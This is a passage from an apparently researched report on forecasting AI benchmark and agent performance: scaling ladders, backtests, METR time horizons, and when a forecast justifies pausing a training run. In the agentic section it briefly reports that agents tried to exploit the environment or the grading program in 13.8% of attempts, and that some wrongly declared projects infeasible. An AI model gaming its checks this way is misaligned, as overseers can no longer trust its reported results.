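Noise is the relevant measure for forecasts of absolute scores. When Heineman and colleagues used the ladder to predict the 13B model's scores, the noise in that model's last 30 checkpoints had a correlation of 0.65 with the forecast's relative error across benchmarks, accounting for about 43% of the variation in error. Because this noise is measured on the target model's own checkpoints, a developer can use it to interpret a past forecast's error but not to anticipate the error of a new forecast.

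A developer can measure the noise in the largest of the small runs before training the large model. In the OLMo 2 ladder study, this noise had a correlation of 0.82 with the conversion error, but only 0.32 with the errors of the full forecasts for the 7B model, which Bhagia and colleagues list for the same ten tasks. Low noise in the small runs is therefore a reason to prefer one benchmark to another, but a developer can't use it to tell how large the forecast's error will be. ARC-Challenge, for example, had about average noise and the largest forecast error.

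Noise also limits how accurate a forecast can reliably be. Suppose the target model answers 164 problems once each, sampling adds a standard deviation of 3.2 points, and retraining with a new seed adds 1.5. The combined standard deviation is √(3.2² + 1.5²) ≈ 3.5 points. A forecast that predicted the average result exactly would still miss the measured score by 2.8 points on average. With ten answers per problem, the average miss would drop to 1.4 points. If a method's reported error on a single target is smaller than the average miss expected from noise, that is probably due to luck.

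### Ways to reduce noise

The remedy that takes the least compute is to average the scores of the last few checkpoints instead of using only the final one. Heineman and colleagues tested this on forecasts of task loss, measured in bits per byte. Averaging the small runs' scores this way reduced the forecast error on 20 of the 30 benchmarks, though usually only slightly. The relative error fell from 7.5% to 3.9% on GSM8K but rose from 7.7% to 8.9% on HumanEval.

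Measuring bits per byte instead of the usual score made a bigger difference. The table shows some results from forecasting the 13B model's performance using models with up to about 1 billion parameters.

| Benchmark | Signal-to-noise ratio, usual score | Signal-to-noise ratio, bits per byte | Relative error, usual score | Relative error, bits per byte |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MBPP (programming) | 2.0 | 41.8 | 23.6% | 1.0% |
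| GSM8K | 1.2 | 7.0 | 38.6% | 5.9% |
| MMLU | 9.8 | 35.9 | 4.3% | 0.4% |
| Jeopardy (trivia) | 20.2 | 22.6 | 3.5% | 18.6% |
| SQuAD (reading) | 23.8 | 29.0 | 7.6% | 27.8% |

The forecast error fell on 73% of the benchmarks, with the largest improvement on tasks that small models can hardly do. But the last two columns don't measure quite the same thing, because a developer still has to convert a bits-per-byte forecast into a score.

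Dropping the noisiest parts of a benchmark can also help. A set of 16 MMLU subjects had a higher signal-to-noise ratio than all 57 together and ranked datasets slightly better. Labeling errors may be part of the reason, since ten of the 20 subjects with the most errors were also among the 20 with the lowest signal-to-noise ratios. A forecast for the 16 subjects is not a forecast of the full MMLU score, though, so developers have to say which one they are predicting.

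### Prompt format

Using more questions or more answers does not average out the differences caused by prompt format. *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (2023) found that small changes in layout could move Llama 2 13B's accuracy on a task by up to 76 points. That is an extreme case; for GPT-3.5, the median spread between formats was 6.4 points, according to *EvalSafetyGap* (2026). Later models are still sensitive to format. *A Single Character can Make or Break Your LLM Evals* (2025) reports shifts of 30 points from changing only the separator between the examples in a prompt. In *Brittlebench* (2026), changes that kept the meaning of the questions lowered average performance by up to about 21%, and the strongest models were sensitive in much the same way as smaller ones.

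Fixing the format in advance removes the variation between tests of one model, but it doesn't guarantee a smooth trend across models, because a format that suits one model often doesn't suit another. If the chosen format suits the small runs but not the target, the forecast will be too high. It is safer to test the small runs with several formats and forecast the average.

### How to build a backtest

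A backtest applies a forecasting method to existing models while withholding the results it is supposed to predict. The forecaster can withhold results by scale, fitting the curve to models below some amount of compute and predicting the performance of those above it, or by date, using only what was available on a certain day.

Holding out models by scale and holding them out by date can give different answers. Ruan and colleagues fitted their observational scaling laws on models that included Phi-2, from 2023, and tested them on models that included BLOOM, from 2022. This is a fair test of extrapolation from less training compute to more, but nobody could have made that forecast before BLOOM was trained. For a developer with a ladder of small training runs, holding out by scale is the natural choice. The gap between the largest small run and the held-out model should be as wide as the gap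 the developer will face, since a method that works over a factor of 5 may fail over a factor of 100.

Information about the held-out models can leak in at several points.

- The conversion from loss to score may use checkpoints of the target. The forecast of MMLU scores in the letter format for OLMo 2 was within 0.4 points partly for this reason.
- The forecaster may put the target's measured loss into the second step, which tests the conversion but not the whole forecast.
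- The forecaster may try several formulas, or 80 proxy metrics, and report the one that came closest. The choice then counts as a fitted step, and needs its own held-out data.
- A random split of the data leaves points on both sides of each test point, so the method only has to fill gaps.

The method's forecasts also need to be compared with a naive forecast. One option is to predict that the target will score the same as the largest small run, and another is to extend a straight line through the two largest runs. Suppose the largest small run scores 60% on one benchmark and 88% on another, the target scores 72% and 90%, and the method misses both by 3 points. Predicting no change would miss by 12 points on the first benchmark and 2 points on the second, so the method is better than the naive forecast on the first and worse on the second, which its average error of 3 points doesn't show.

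If the method gives intervals, the developer should count how often they contain the actual result in the backtest. An 80% interval should contain it about four times in five. Eight benchmarks provide only a weak check, because even perfectly calibrated 80% intervals would contain five or fewer of the eight results about 20% of the time. The check is even weaker when all eight scores come from one target model, because they are not independent. An unusually good or bad training run would shift them all together. A developer therefore learns more by testing the method on several target models than by adding benchmarks for the same one.

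### Choosing the tasks

A forecaster should fix the list of benchmarks before seeing any errors, because choosing benchmarks afterwards can make a mediocre method look excellent. If a method's errors on ten benchmarks are random with a standard deviation of 5 points, its average miss is about 4 points. If the forecaster reports only the four benchmarks with the smallest errors, the average miss drops to about 1.5 points.

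The OLMo 2 ladder's average relative error for the 7B model depends heavily on which tasks are included. It is 1.4% on the four tasks that Bhagia and colleagues highlight and 5.8% on all ten they examined. They published every error, so readers can calculate both figures. The 5.8% is a better guide for a developer who has no results yet on a new benchmark.

A developer can reasonably leave out a task if the rule for excluding it uses only the small runs. For example, the developer could decide beforehand to drop every benchmark that has fewer than 500 questions or on which the largest of the small runs scores less than 5 points above chance. The developer should then report how many benchmarks the rule excluded.

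Averages over many tasks are usually easier to predict than individual tasks. In *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?*, Owen (2024) ran a backtest by scale on published model families. For extrapolations over a tenfold increase in compute, the average error was 6 percentage points for the combined score on BIG-Bench Hard, a difficult subset of BIG-Bench, and 18 points for individual BIG-Bench tasks. The 18-point error is much larger than the ladder's average of about 4 points, even though the ladder extrapolated much further. The ladder's error was probably smaller partly because its small models were trained for forecasting with a fixed recipe, and partly because of the choice of tasks.

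Averaging several benchmarks doesn't make a forecast accurate when the small models fail at most of the tasks. In Heineman and colleagues' tests, the relative error was 46% for an average of six math benchmarks and 30% for an average of four programming benchmarks, compared with 1.4% for HellaSwag alone. When every small model scores near zero on every task, the forecasts are likely to be wrong in the same direction, so their errors don't cancel.

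### Forecasts of scores by date

People have also forecast the best score that any model will reach by a given date. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored 18 months of these forecasts in October 2026 and found that most were too low. Superforecasters (people with very good records in forecasting world events) and the general public underestimated progress the most, AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it.

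Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, an earlier check of forecasts, had a more mixed result. It covers a survey of 421 people, most of whom expected rapid progress.

| Forecaster | Benchmark | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Todd | FrontierMath (hard mathematics) | 32% by end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Todd | LiveCodeBench Pro (programming contests) | 23% by end of 2026 | 53% by end of 2025 |
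| Survey median | FrontierMath | 40% by end of 2025 | 40.7% |
| Survey median | Cybench (computer security) | 62% by end of 2025 | 82% |
| Survey median | OSWorld (computer use) | 60% by end of 2025 | 72.6% |
| Survey median | SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | 88% by end of 2025 | 80.9% |

Todd gives two reasons why the forecasts were too low. Progress had sped up in 2024, and Todd often assumed a rate halfway between the old trend and the new one, but the faster trend continued. Todd also treated low scores as if they grew by a fixed number of points. On the curves that benchmarks tend to follow, a rise from 2% to 4% is about as large a step as a rise from 10% to 20%, so a small early gain can precede a very large one. A sigmoid or a power law in the log of the score has this property.

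These results are weak evidence of whether a scaling law can predict a planned model's score, because a forecast for a particular date also depends on companies' spending and new techniques. During the 2025 survey, OpenAI's reasoning model o3 raised the best known FrontierMath score from 2% to 24%. A law fitted to earlier pretrained models could have accurately predicted the score of every model trained the same way and still missed that jump. A forecast can also be accurate even if the scaling law behind it is wrong, because a forecaster who overestimates the growth of compute may underestimate its effect by enough to cancel the error.

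A forecaster can separate the forecast of a model's score from the forecast of its date by stating the assumptions behind the score. For example, they might predict a score of 60% for a model trained with 10^26 FLOP and a named recipe, and separately estimate when someone will train it. If the model scores 61% but arrives a year early, the scaling forecast was good even though the date was wrong.

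## Forecasting performance on agentic tasks

In an agentic task, a model works toward a goal over many steps and chooses each action after seeing the result of the one before. On SWE-bench Verified, for example, the model receives a real software project's code and a bug report. It has to find the faulty file, edit it and test the repair. A separate program then checks the finished code. The model acts through a scaffold, a program that gives it tools such as a command line, returns their output and limits how long it can work.

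The series of small models usually trained for forecasting provides little information about performance on agentic tasks. Most of these models have about a billion parameters or fewer and would probably fail every task. Even the largest Llama 2 model solved almost none of the APPS problems, which require only a single program and no tool use.

Agentic tasks also take far more computation to test than multiple-choice questions. *SWE-Marathon* (Desai, Hu and colleagues, 2026) set agents 20 projects that would each take a human expert 40 to 400 hours, such as rewriting the Kubernetes software in another programming language. No agent succeeded in more than 30% of its attempts. The average attempt used 27.2 million tokens, so five attempts at each project came to about 2.7 billion tokens per agent. The resulting score is still imprecise. At a score of 30%, the standard error is 4.6 percentage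 points if all 100 attempts are independent, and about 10 points if an agent either always or never solves a given project.

### How success compounds over many steps

If a task has n steps, each step succeeds with probability p, and a single mistake makes the attempt fail, the chance of success is p^n. The table includes the median step counts that Desai and colleagues list for SWE-bench (187) and SWE-Marathon (2,347).

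| Success per step | 20 steps | 187 steps | 2,347 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 36% | 0.007% | About 0 |
| 99% | 82% | 15% | About 0 |
| 99.9% | 98% | 83% | 10% |
| 99.99% | 99.8% | 98% | 79% |

Improving the success rate per step from 99% to 99.9% raises the chance of finishing a 187-step task from 15% to 83%. Small per-step improvements can therefore make scores on such tasks jump, as Schaeffer and colleagues described for answers of several tokens.

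OpenAI's pass-rate law for GPT-4 removes such jumps by taking the log of the pass rate, but a forecaster can use it only after observing some successes. A model that succeeds at each step 95% of the time would finish a 187-step task about once in 15,000 attempts, and few developers could run that many attempts at every task.

Real agents can do better than this calculation predicts because they can notice and correct mistakes. If an agent gets each step right 95% of the time and corrects four out of five of its errors, only 1% of steps leave a lasting mistake. Its chance of finishing 20 steps rises from 36% to 82%. A forecast based only on single-step accuracy would miss this improvement.

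Steps are not independent either. An agent that misreads the assignment at the start may carry out every later step correctly and still fail. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that, on tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and 3 hours, a GPT-5 agent succeeded every time on about a third and failed every time on another third. If all steps carried the same independent risk, most of these tasks would have had middling success rates. In SWE-Marathon, many failures happened because agents checked their own work poorly, declared a project infeasible or stopped too early, rather than because of a slip in a single step.

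### Predicting agent scores from ordinary benchmarks

Ruan and colleagues tested whether their observational scaling laws extend to agents. They used instruction-tuned models, including proprietary ones, and two collections of agentic tasks, AgentBench and AgentBoard. They calculated each model's principal components from its scores on seven ordinary benchmarks, then fitted a curve to predict overall agent scores from those components.

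They held out the top tenth of the models on each collection, which were GPT-4 and Claude 2 on AgentBench and GPT-4 alone on AgentBoard, so the test consists of three predictions about two models. All three were accurate, even though the models used for fitting scored more than 10% lower than the held-out models. HumanEval had a large weight in both fitted curves. General knowledge also mattered on AgentBench, and mathematical reasoning on AgentBoard.

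This is encouraging evidence that agent scores are connected to simpler abilities, but three predictions are too few to tell how large an error to expect. Both targets were also averages over many tasks, and the method again needed the target model's scores on ordinary benchmarks.

### Predicting agent scores from release dates

Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) wanted to forecast the best agent score at a future date, using only information companies usually publish. They compared six methods. Each predicts the benchmark score from either training compute or release date, either directly or through one of two measures of general capability.

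One of these measures is the first principal component of a model's benchmark scores. The other is its Elo rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where users choose the better of two models' answers. As in chess, a model's rating rises when it beats highly rated opponents.

For the two-step routes, Pimpale and colleagues fitted a straight line and then a sigmoid σ:

z = cx + d

y = σ(ez + f)

Here x is the date or the log of compute, z is the capability measure and y is the benchmark score. They fitted the line only to frontier models, meaning those that beat every model with an earlier date or less compute. They fitted the sigmoid to all models, assuming that a given capability leads to the same score whether or not a model is at the frontier. For models trained on unusually large amounts of data, they replaced the actual compute with the smallest compute that would give the same loss under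 the Chinchilla law.

Their backtest covered 38 models and six benchmarks. They divided the models into four groups by release date, fitted each route to the earliest group and predicted the next, then added that group to the fit and repeated the process. The table gives frontier models' root-mean-square error, a kind of average in which large misses count for more. An error of 0.10 is 10 percentage points.

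| Starting point | Directly to score | Through Elo | Through first component |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 0.119 | 0.197 | 0.105 |
| Release date | 0.125 | 0.095 | 0.082 |

Release date gave better forecasts than compute on both two-step routes, probably because it reflects better algorithms as well as larger training runs. The differences are uncertain because few models in each group were at the frontier.

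The six benchmarks tested instruction following, mathematics, science questions and other kinds of reasoning, but none tested agentic tasks. Some of the test windows were only two months long, so errors of 8 to 10 points are weak evidence of how accurate forecasts a year ahead would be.

For the agentic forecasts, Pimpale and colleagues used the method that predicts scores from release date through Elo, which had come second. They chose it because developers no longer publish the training compute of most frontier models, while nearly all of those models have an Elo rating. They ran 17 models on SWE-bench Verified and on Cybench, a set of computer security tasks, using one simple scaffold. For RE-Bench, which tests machine-learning research engineering, they used METR's results for eight models. A score of 1 on RE-Bench matches the performance of human experts.

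They published two forecasts for each benchmark, SWE-bench Verified and Cybench, one for the simple scaffold and one for the best publicly reported setup. The last column uses the best scores at the end of 2025, taken from Epoch AI's check of that year's forecasts.

| Benchmark | Setup | Forecast for January 2026 | Best score at end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | Best public | 87% | 80.9% |
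| SWE-bench Verified | Simple scaffold | 54% | Not comparable |
| Cybench | Best public | 66% | 82% |
| Cybench | Simple scaffold | 55% | Not comparable |
| RE-Bench | METR's | 0.73 | Not comparable |

The SWE-bench forecast was about 6 points too high and the Cybench forecast 16 points too low. Both errors were smaller than the error from assuming no progress on SWE-bench, where the best public score with Claude 3.5 Sonnet at the time of the forecasts was 62.2%, 19 points below the eventual result. The median forecasts in Epoch AI's survey were almost the same and missed in the same directions. The fitted curve did about as well as a group of well-informed people, and was slightly more accurate on both benchmarks.

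Pimpale and colleagues had noticed that the two Cybench forecasts were close together and suggested that few people had yet worked on getting high scores on the benchmark. Later work on Cybench setups may explain part of the forecast error. They had also warned that their method did not account for reasoning models, which could make the forecasts too low.

The best public scores can't be used to check the simple-scaffold forecasts, because checking them requires running the same scaffold, with the same limits, on the models of early 2026. The RE-Bench forecast is also hard to check, because METR now includes RE-Bench tasks in a larger suite and reports one combined result, which is not on the same scale as the forecast score of 0.73.

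The method's forecasts of when models will reach a fixed score are uncertain. With the best setups, Pimpale and colleagues expected 90% on SWE-bench Verified around March 2026, with a 95% interval from October 2025 to September 2027. For matching the experts on RE-Bench, their central date was December 2026, with an interval from August 2025 to May 2033.

### How elicitation changes the target

Elicitation means getting the best performance out of a finished model. The simple scaffold gave each model a command line, a Python interpreter and a file editor, with a limit of 50 messages and 2 million tokens. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored about 33% on SWE-bench Verified with this scaffold and 62.2% with the best public one. Top scaffolds usually let a model use more computation, for example by retrying, and include prompts written for the benchmark's kind of task.

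The 29-point gap is about three times the typical error in the backtest, so a forecaster who predicted a model's ability perfectly could still miss its published score by a wide margin by assuming the wrong scaffold. In Pimpale and colleagues' forecasts, the simple scaffold reaches 90% on SWE-bench Verified in January 2028, almost two years after the best setups do.

A forecaster can handle this by predicting the score with a fixed scaffold and then adding a separate estimate for elicitation. The improvement from 33% to 62.2% is 1.2 in log-odds. If a new model's forecast with the simple scaffold is 70%, the same improvement would take it to 89%. But the gain may differ for a stronger model, which may need less help from its scaffold or make better use of extra attempts. A forecaster could check for this by fitting separate curves for two scaffolds tested on the same models, as Ruan and colleagues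 did for chain-of-thought prompting.

A trend fitted to results from many scaffolds is hard to interpret because part of it comes from better scaffolds and part from better models. Pimpale and colleagues' forecast for the best setups uses such a trend, so a developer who extends it is also assuming that scaffolds will keep improving at the same rate.

The same named model can be tested in different configurations. Desai and colleagues tested GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's own coding program, where it could take in 400,000 tokens at once, and in a neutral scaffold called Terminus 2, where it could take in 1 million. They also found that agents tried to exploit the environment or the checking program in 13.8% of attempts, instead of doing the work as intended. A forecast of an agent's score therefore has to specify the scaffold, the token limit and how the testers will count such attempts.

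### Time horizons

A fixed benchmark stops being useful once models score close to 100%. METR therefore reports a time horizon, which measures task difficulty by how long the tasks take human experts. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task it is predicted to complete 50% of the time. This length refers to the experts' working time, not the model's, which is usually several times shorter.

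METR times skilled people on most of its tasks, runs the model six times on each and fits a logistic curve to the results. With t for the human time and h for the 50% horizon, the curve is

P(success) = 1/(1 + (t/h)^β),

where a larger β means that success falls off more sharply with length. GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes, according to tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, a collection of forum posts. Those two figures imply a β of about 0.8. The curve then predicts that GPT-5 would complete 26% of 8-hour tasks, and a model with twice its horizon 39%.

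The 80% horizon also tests the compounding model. If every minute of work carried the same risk of a fatal mistake, a model with GPT-5's 50% horizon would have an 80% horizon of about 44 minutes. The measured figure is shorter, which fits METR's finding that tasks of similar length vary greatly in difficulty for a model. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) reports that the time a task takes humans still strongly predicts whether a model succeeds, and that agents seem to struggle more with stringing actions together than with single steps.

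People usually forecast a future horizon by assuming that it keeps doubling at a constant rate. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) puts the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. The choice of doubling time makes a large difference within a year. The table starts from a horizon of 5 hours, roughly that of Claude Opus 4.5, which had the longest measured horizon in January 2026.

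| Doubling time | Horizon one year later |
|---|---|
| 210 days | 17 hours |
| 185 days | 20 hours |
| 135 days | 33 hours |
| 110 days | 50 hours |

### Cotra's forecast for 2026

In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted that the longest 50% time horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 20th percentile of about 15 hours and an 80th percentile of about 40. The long-run trend implied slightly less than 20 hours, but Cotra predicted more because progress might have sped up.

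The forecast held for less than two months. METR estimated a time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released only two and a half months after Opus 4.5. In March, Cotra (2026) raised the forecast to more than 100 hours in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*.

The estimate behind the revision was very imprecise, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR's suite had only 19 software tasks longer than 8 hours, and Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time. Once a model can do most of the longest tasks, the data hardly constrain the task length at which its success rate falls to 50%. By May, METR was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. A time horizon saturates later than an ordinary benchmark score because testers can add longer tasks without changing the scale, but someone has to build and time those tasks.

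Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) updated METR's measurements on November 20 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, using a new suite that adds much longer tasks. Citing The Information, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon is doubling every 3.6 months.

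If that means a 50% horizon of about 40 hours, Cotra's January median was too low by a factor of 1.7, and the result is at the top of her 20th-to-80th percentile range. The March figure looks too high so far. At the reported growth rate, going from 40 to 100 hours would take almost five months, although a newer model could still surpass GPT-6 Astra by the end of the year.

The grade depends on how accurate the measured horizons are. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, repeated METR's analysis while allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the people timed were unusually fast or slow. With an error that large, a measured horizon of 40 hours could actually be anywhere from 17 to 92 hours, a range that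 includes the January median. The growth rate is therefore a more reliable target for a forecast than the horizon on a particular date.

Growth rates in time horizons can also mislead, because the same proportional increase can be harder at some lengths than at others. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalyzed 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the log of the time humans need for a task. Tasks of 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally difficult for models, so a tenfold increase in horizon from 3 to 30 minutes was much easier than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours. A trend fitted while models' horizons were passing through this range would overestimate their later progress.

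Small samples add to the problem at any task length. *How to game the METR plot* objects to drawing large conclusions from only 14 tasks. It notes that Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded on almost 60% of tasks between one and two hours long, but had an estimated horizon of 59 minutes because the model solved none of the tasks between two and four hours, which pulled the fitted curve down.

Forecasters have also overestimated progress, so Cotra's experience in early 2026 does not show that extrapolations are always too low. Greenblatt thought an 8-hour horizon by August 2025 was a real possibility, but GPT-5 reached just over 2 hours that month. A commenter on tdo's posts noted that the *AI 2027* scenario put SWE-bench scores at 85% by the end of August 2025, when the best actual score was 75%.

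### Horizons on other kinds of work

METR's tasks are mostly in software, machine learning and computer security. They are self-contained, and a program can check the answer. Time horizons for other work can be very different, so a forecast for one kind of task may be useless for another.

For software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas, Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* predicts a 50% horizon of years to decades by the end of 2026. At 90% reliability, it predicts a horizon of only hours or days. Cotra argues that a team can often split a month of work into pieces, so an agent that reliably handles 80-hour tasks might make progress on projects of almost any size. A horizon measured in months would then be less useful to a forecaster than one measured in hours.

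Models did poorly on tasks that require judgment in METR's November tests. METR asked them to design new evaluations for AI systems, and its staff found none of the evaluations useful, as Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers can apply reinforcement learning most easily where a program can check the result, so gains on METR's usual tasks may not carry over to tasks that require judgment.

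*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolated horizons with figures from work inside OpenAI and Google. At 80% reliability, the extrapolated horizons for matched models are 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. The comparison is weaker than those multiples suggest, because Naam inferred the METR-style horizons from the Epoch Capabilities Index instead of using direct measurements. Real work also includes some tasks that nobody could complete as stated. If 15% of tasks are impossible, a model has to complete 94% of the others to reach 80% overall, so its horizon will be short however capable it is. Still, METR itself found that agents do worse on messy tasks, and much worse when people judge the whole result than when automatic tests score it, so a forecast from METR's tasks should not be read as a forecast of success in ordinary jobs.

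### From dates to small runs

Ruan and colleagues based their forecasts on the target model's scores on other benchmarks, while Pimpale and colleagues, like Cotra, used dates. None of them started from small training runs. A date-based forecast is the same whether the planned model is trained with 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP, so a developer can't use it to estimate what the larger run would add.

A developer could try to combine the methods by using a ladder to forecast ordinary benchmark scores, then converting those into an agent score with a curve like Ruan and colleagues'. But that curve is based on instruction-tuned models, while a ladder usually predicts the scores of pretrained models. The developer would have to add the effect of reinforcement learning, which nobody can yet forecast well across model sizes, and then the effect of the scaffold. A scaffold effect as large as Claude 3.5 Sonnet's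 would raise a 50% forecast to 77%.

A developer could also look for a measurement on which small models make visible progress. For example, the developer could take the record of a successful attempt by a strong agent, show a small model the first 50 steps, and measure the probability it gives to the next one. rBridge applies the same idea to written reasoning. This probability would be a smooth measure of single-step skill, but the small model would always be continuing from the strong agent's steps. The test would therefore not measure whether the small model can recover from its own mistakes, which is one of the abilities that separate a good agent from a poor one.

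Partial credit would capture some of that ability. The Kubernetes project in SWE-Marathon has about 3,600 tests, and an agent can pass most of them and still fail the project. A medium-sized model might pass 5% of the tests while completing no project at all, so the share of tests passed could show a trend well before the success rate does. The developer would then have to estimate how the share of tests passed relates to the success rate, using existing models that complete at least some projects.

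## Deciding whether a forecast is precise enough to start or continue a training run

Whether an error of 4 or 10 points matters depends on the decision the forecast is for. Suppose a developer decides that any model scoring 60 or more on a computer-security benchmark needs stronger safeguards, which aren't ready yet. The developer wants to know whether the next model will score below 60. No forecast can guarantee this, so the developer has to decide what chance of a score of 60 or more is acceptable.

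### The break-even probability

Let p be the chance that the finished model crosses the level, H the average harm if it does so before the safeguards are ready, and S the cost of stopping until they are. Going ahead has an expected cost of pH, so it is the better choice only if

p < S/H.

If stopping costs $100 million and an unprepared crossing causes $10 billion of harm on average, the break-even probability is 1%. The average can be that high even if most such crossings cause none, for example if one in ten leads to a disaster costing $100 billion.

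OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers risks that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses in a single incident. If stopping still costs $100 million, an average harm of $1 billion gives a break-even probability of 10%, and one of $100 billion gives 0.1%. Estimates of H could easily be wrong by a factor of ten, which would make the break-even probability wrong by the same factor.

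The decision also depends on whose losses the developer counts. The developer would bear most of the losses from stopping, while other people would suffer most of the harm from continuing, so a developer that counts only its own losses will accept too much risk. But if a competitor would soon cross the same level with equally weak safeguards, stopping prevents only part of the harm. If it prevents half, the break-even probability doubles.

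Preparing early usually costs less than stopping a run. If $10 million of extra security would prevent nearly all of a $10 billion harm, it is worth buying once the chance that the model crosses the danger threshold exceeds about 0.1%. A forecast can therefore be too imprecise to show that a run is safe but still precise enough to justify preparations.

The same rule applies partway through a run, except that S excludes money already spent, which stopping can't recover. The developer can also save the model and resume later, so the main drawbacks of stopping are delay and idle hardware.

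### What stopping cost in 2026

Two companies held back large training runs in 2026. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, describes a pause in training and evaluating its most capable models from September 20 to October 1. The company says in *People must remain in control of the future* that the pause hurt its competitive position.

Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and alignment. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) calls this a very substantial delay because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A commenter on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) points out that Anthropic is also moving many researchers from capabilities to safety work, which sets the company back further.

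The delay looks much smaller when measured by its effect on AI progress. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates that it postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of 2 to 3 days, because other research continues. He thinks his model slightly underestimates the delay. Under the same model, waiting 14 days before using each new AI model for AI research would postpone the full automation of that research by about two weeks, if the company kept to the rule throughout.

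The cost of stopping therefore depends on how much other work stops too. Both companies cited safety and security, not a benchmark forecast, so these cases are evidence about S but don't test the decision rule.

### An example with normal errors

Suppose the forecast is 50 points, the level is 60, and forecast errors are normally distributed around zero. The chance that the score reaches 60 depends on the 10-point gap divided by the standard error.

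| Standard error (points) | Gap in standard errors | Chance of crossing | Highest forecast that meets a 1% limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.5 | 1.05 | 15% | 37.9 |
| 5.2 | 1.92 | 2.7% | 47.9 |
| 4.0 | 2.50 | 0.6% | 50.7 |

The first row uses the backtest error from Pimpale and colleagues, who predicted Elo ratings from release dates and then scores from Elo ratings. A 1% limit requires a gap of about 2.3 standard errors, which is 22 points in the first row and 9 in the last. With a gap of 10 points, the forecast is precise enough for this limit only if its standard error is below 4.3 points.

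The second row comes from the OLMo 2 ladder, whose eight errors for the 7B model have a root-mean-square of 5.2 points. Their average size is 3.8 points, but using that as the standard error would understate the chance of crossing by a factor of more than four.

The standard error is itself an estimate, so if it comes from only eight independent forecasts, a 1% limit requires about 2.9 standard errors instead of 2.3. Checking the 1% figure directly would take far more data. Even with no failures, it would take about 300 independent trials to show with 95% confidence that a method's failure rate is below 1%.

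A developer can also use these figures to decide how much a better forecast is worth. Suppose the first forecast is 50 with a standard error of 9.5, and more small runs would reduce the error to 4. The new forecast has about a 53% chance of falling below 50.7 and so meeting the 1% limit. The extra runs are therefore worth at most about half the cost of stopping. If stopping would mean a delay of several weeks, half its cost could easily exceed the cost of another ladder of small runs.

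### Converting the error into compute

If scores rise by 20 points with each tenfold increase in compute, an error of 9.5 points corresponds to a factor of

10^(9.5/20) ≈ 3.0.

The developer is then about as uncertain as someone who knows the scaling curve exactly but knows the run's compute only to within a factor of three. An error of 4 points corresponds to a factor of 1.6.

The safety margin converts to compute in the same way. With a standard error of 9.5 points, the 22-point margin corresponds to a factor of about 13, so the developer can use only a thirteenth of the compute at which the forecast would reach 60. With a standard error of 4 points, the factor is 2.9. Epoch AI estimates that training compute grows fivefold each year. At that rate, the two margins equal about 19 and 8 months of growth, so the more precise forecast would let the developer keep scaling for 11 months longer.

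Converting an error in points to an error in compute depends on the slope of the curve. Under the law that Ruan and colleagues fitted to GSM8K, scores near 50% rise by about 51 points per tenfold increase in compute, so an error of 9.5 points corresponds to a factor of only 1.5 in compute. If scores rise by 5 points per tenfold increase, the same error corresponds to a factor of about 80. The curve is flattest just before a score starts to rise, so a small error in points there can correspond to a very large error in the compute at which the ability appears.

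### Bias and broken trends

The example assumes that forecasts are equally likely to be too high or too low, but most recent forecasts of scores by date were too low. If a method's forecasts are 5 points too low on average, the expected score is 55 instead of 50. With a standard error of 4 points, the chance of crossing the threshold then rises from 0.6% to 11%. With a standard error of 9.5 points, it rises from 15% to 30%. Bias increases the chance by a larger factor for the more precise method, because the developer was relying on a small number of points to keep the risk low.

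Large errors may also be more common than a normal distribution implies. Suppose the standard error is usually 4 points, but one time in 20 the trend breaks and the standard error is 20. The chance of crossing is then

0.95 × 0.6% + 0.05 × 31% ≈ 2.1%.

Most of this risk comes from the rare broken trends. Even if the developer removed all error from the ordinary cases, the risk would still be 1.5%. To meet a 1% limit, the forecast would have to be about 17 points below the level instead of 9.

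One such trend broke in 2026. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analyzed the losses of OpenAI's models on a fixed set of the company's own code. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and at a rate of about 0.156 a year after February 2026. Someone who extended the old trend for nine months from that point would have expected a fall of about 0.02, whereas the new rate implies a fall of 0.12.

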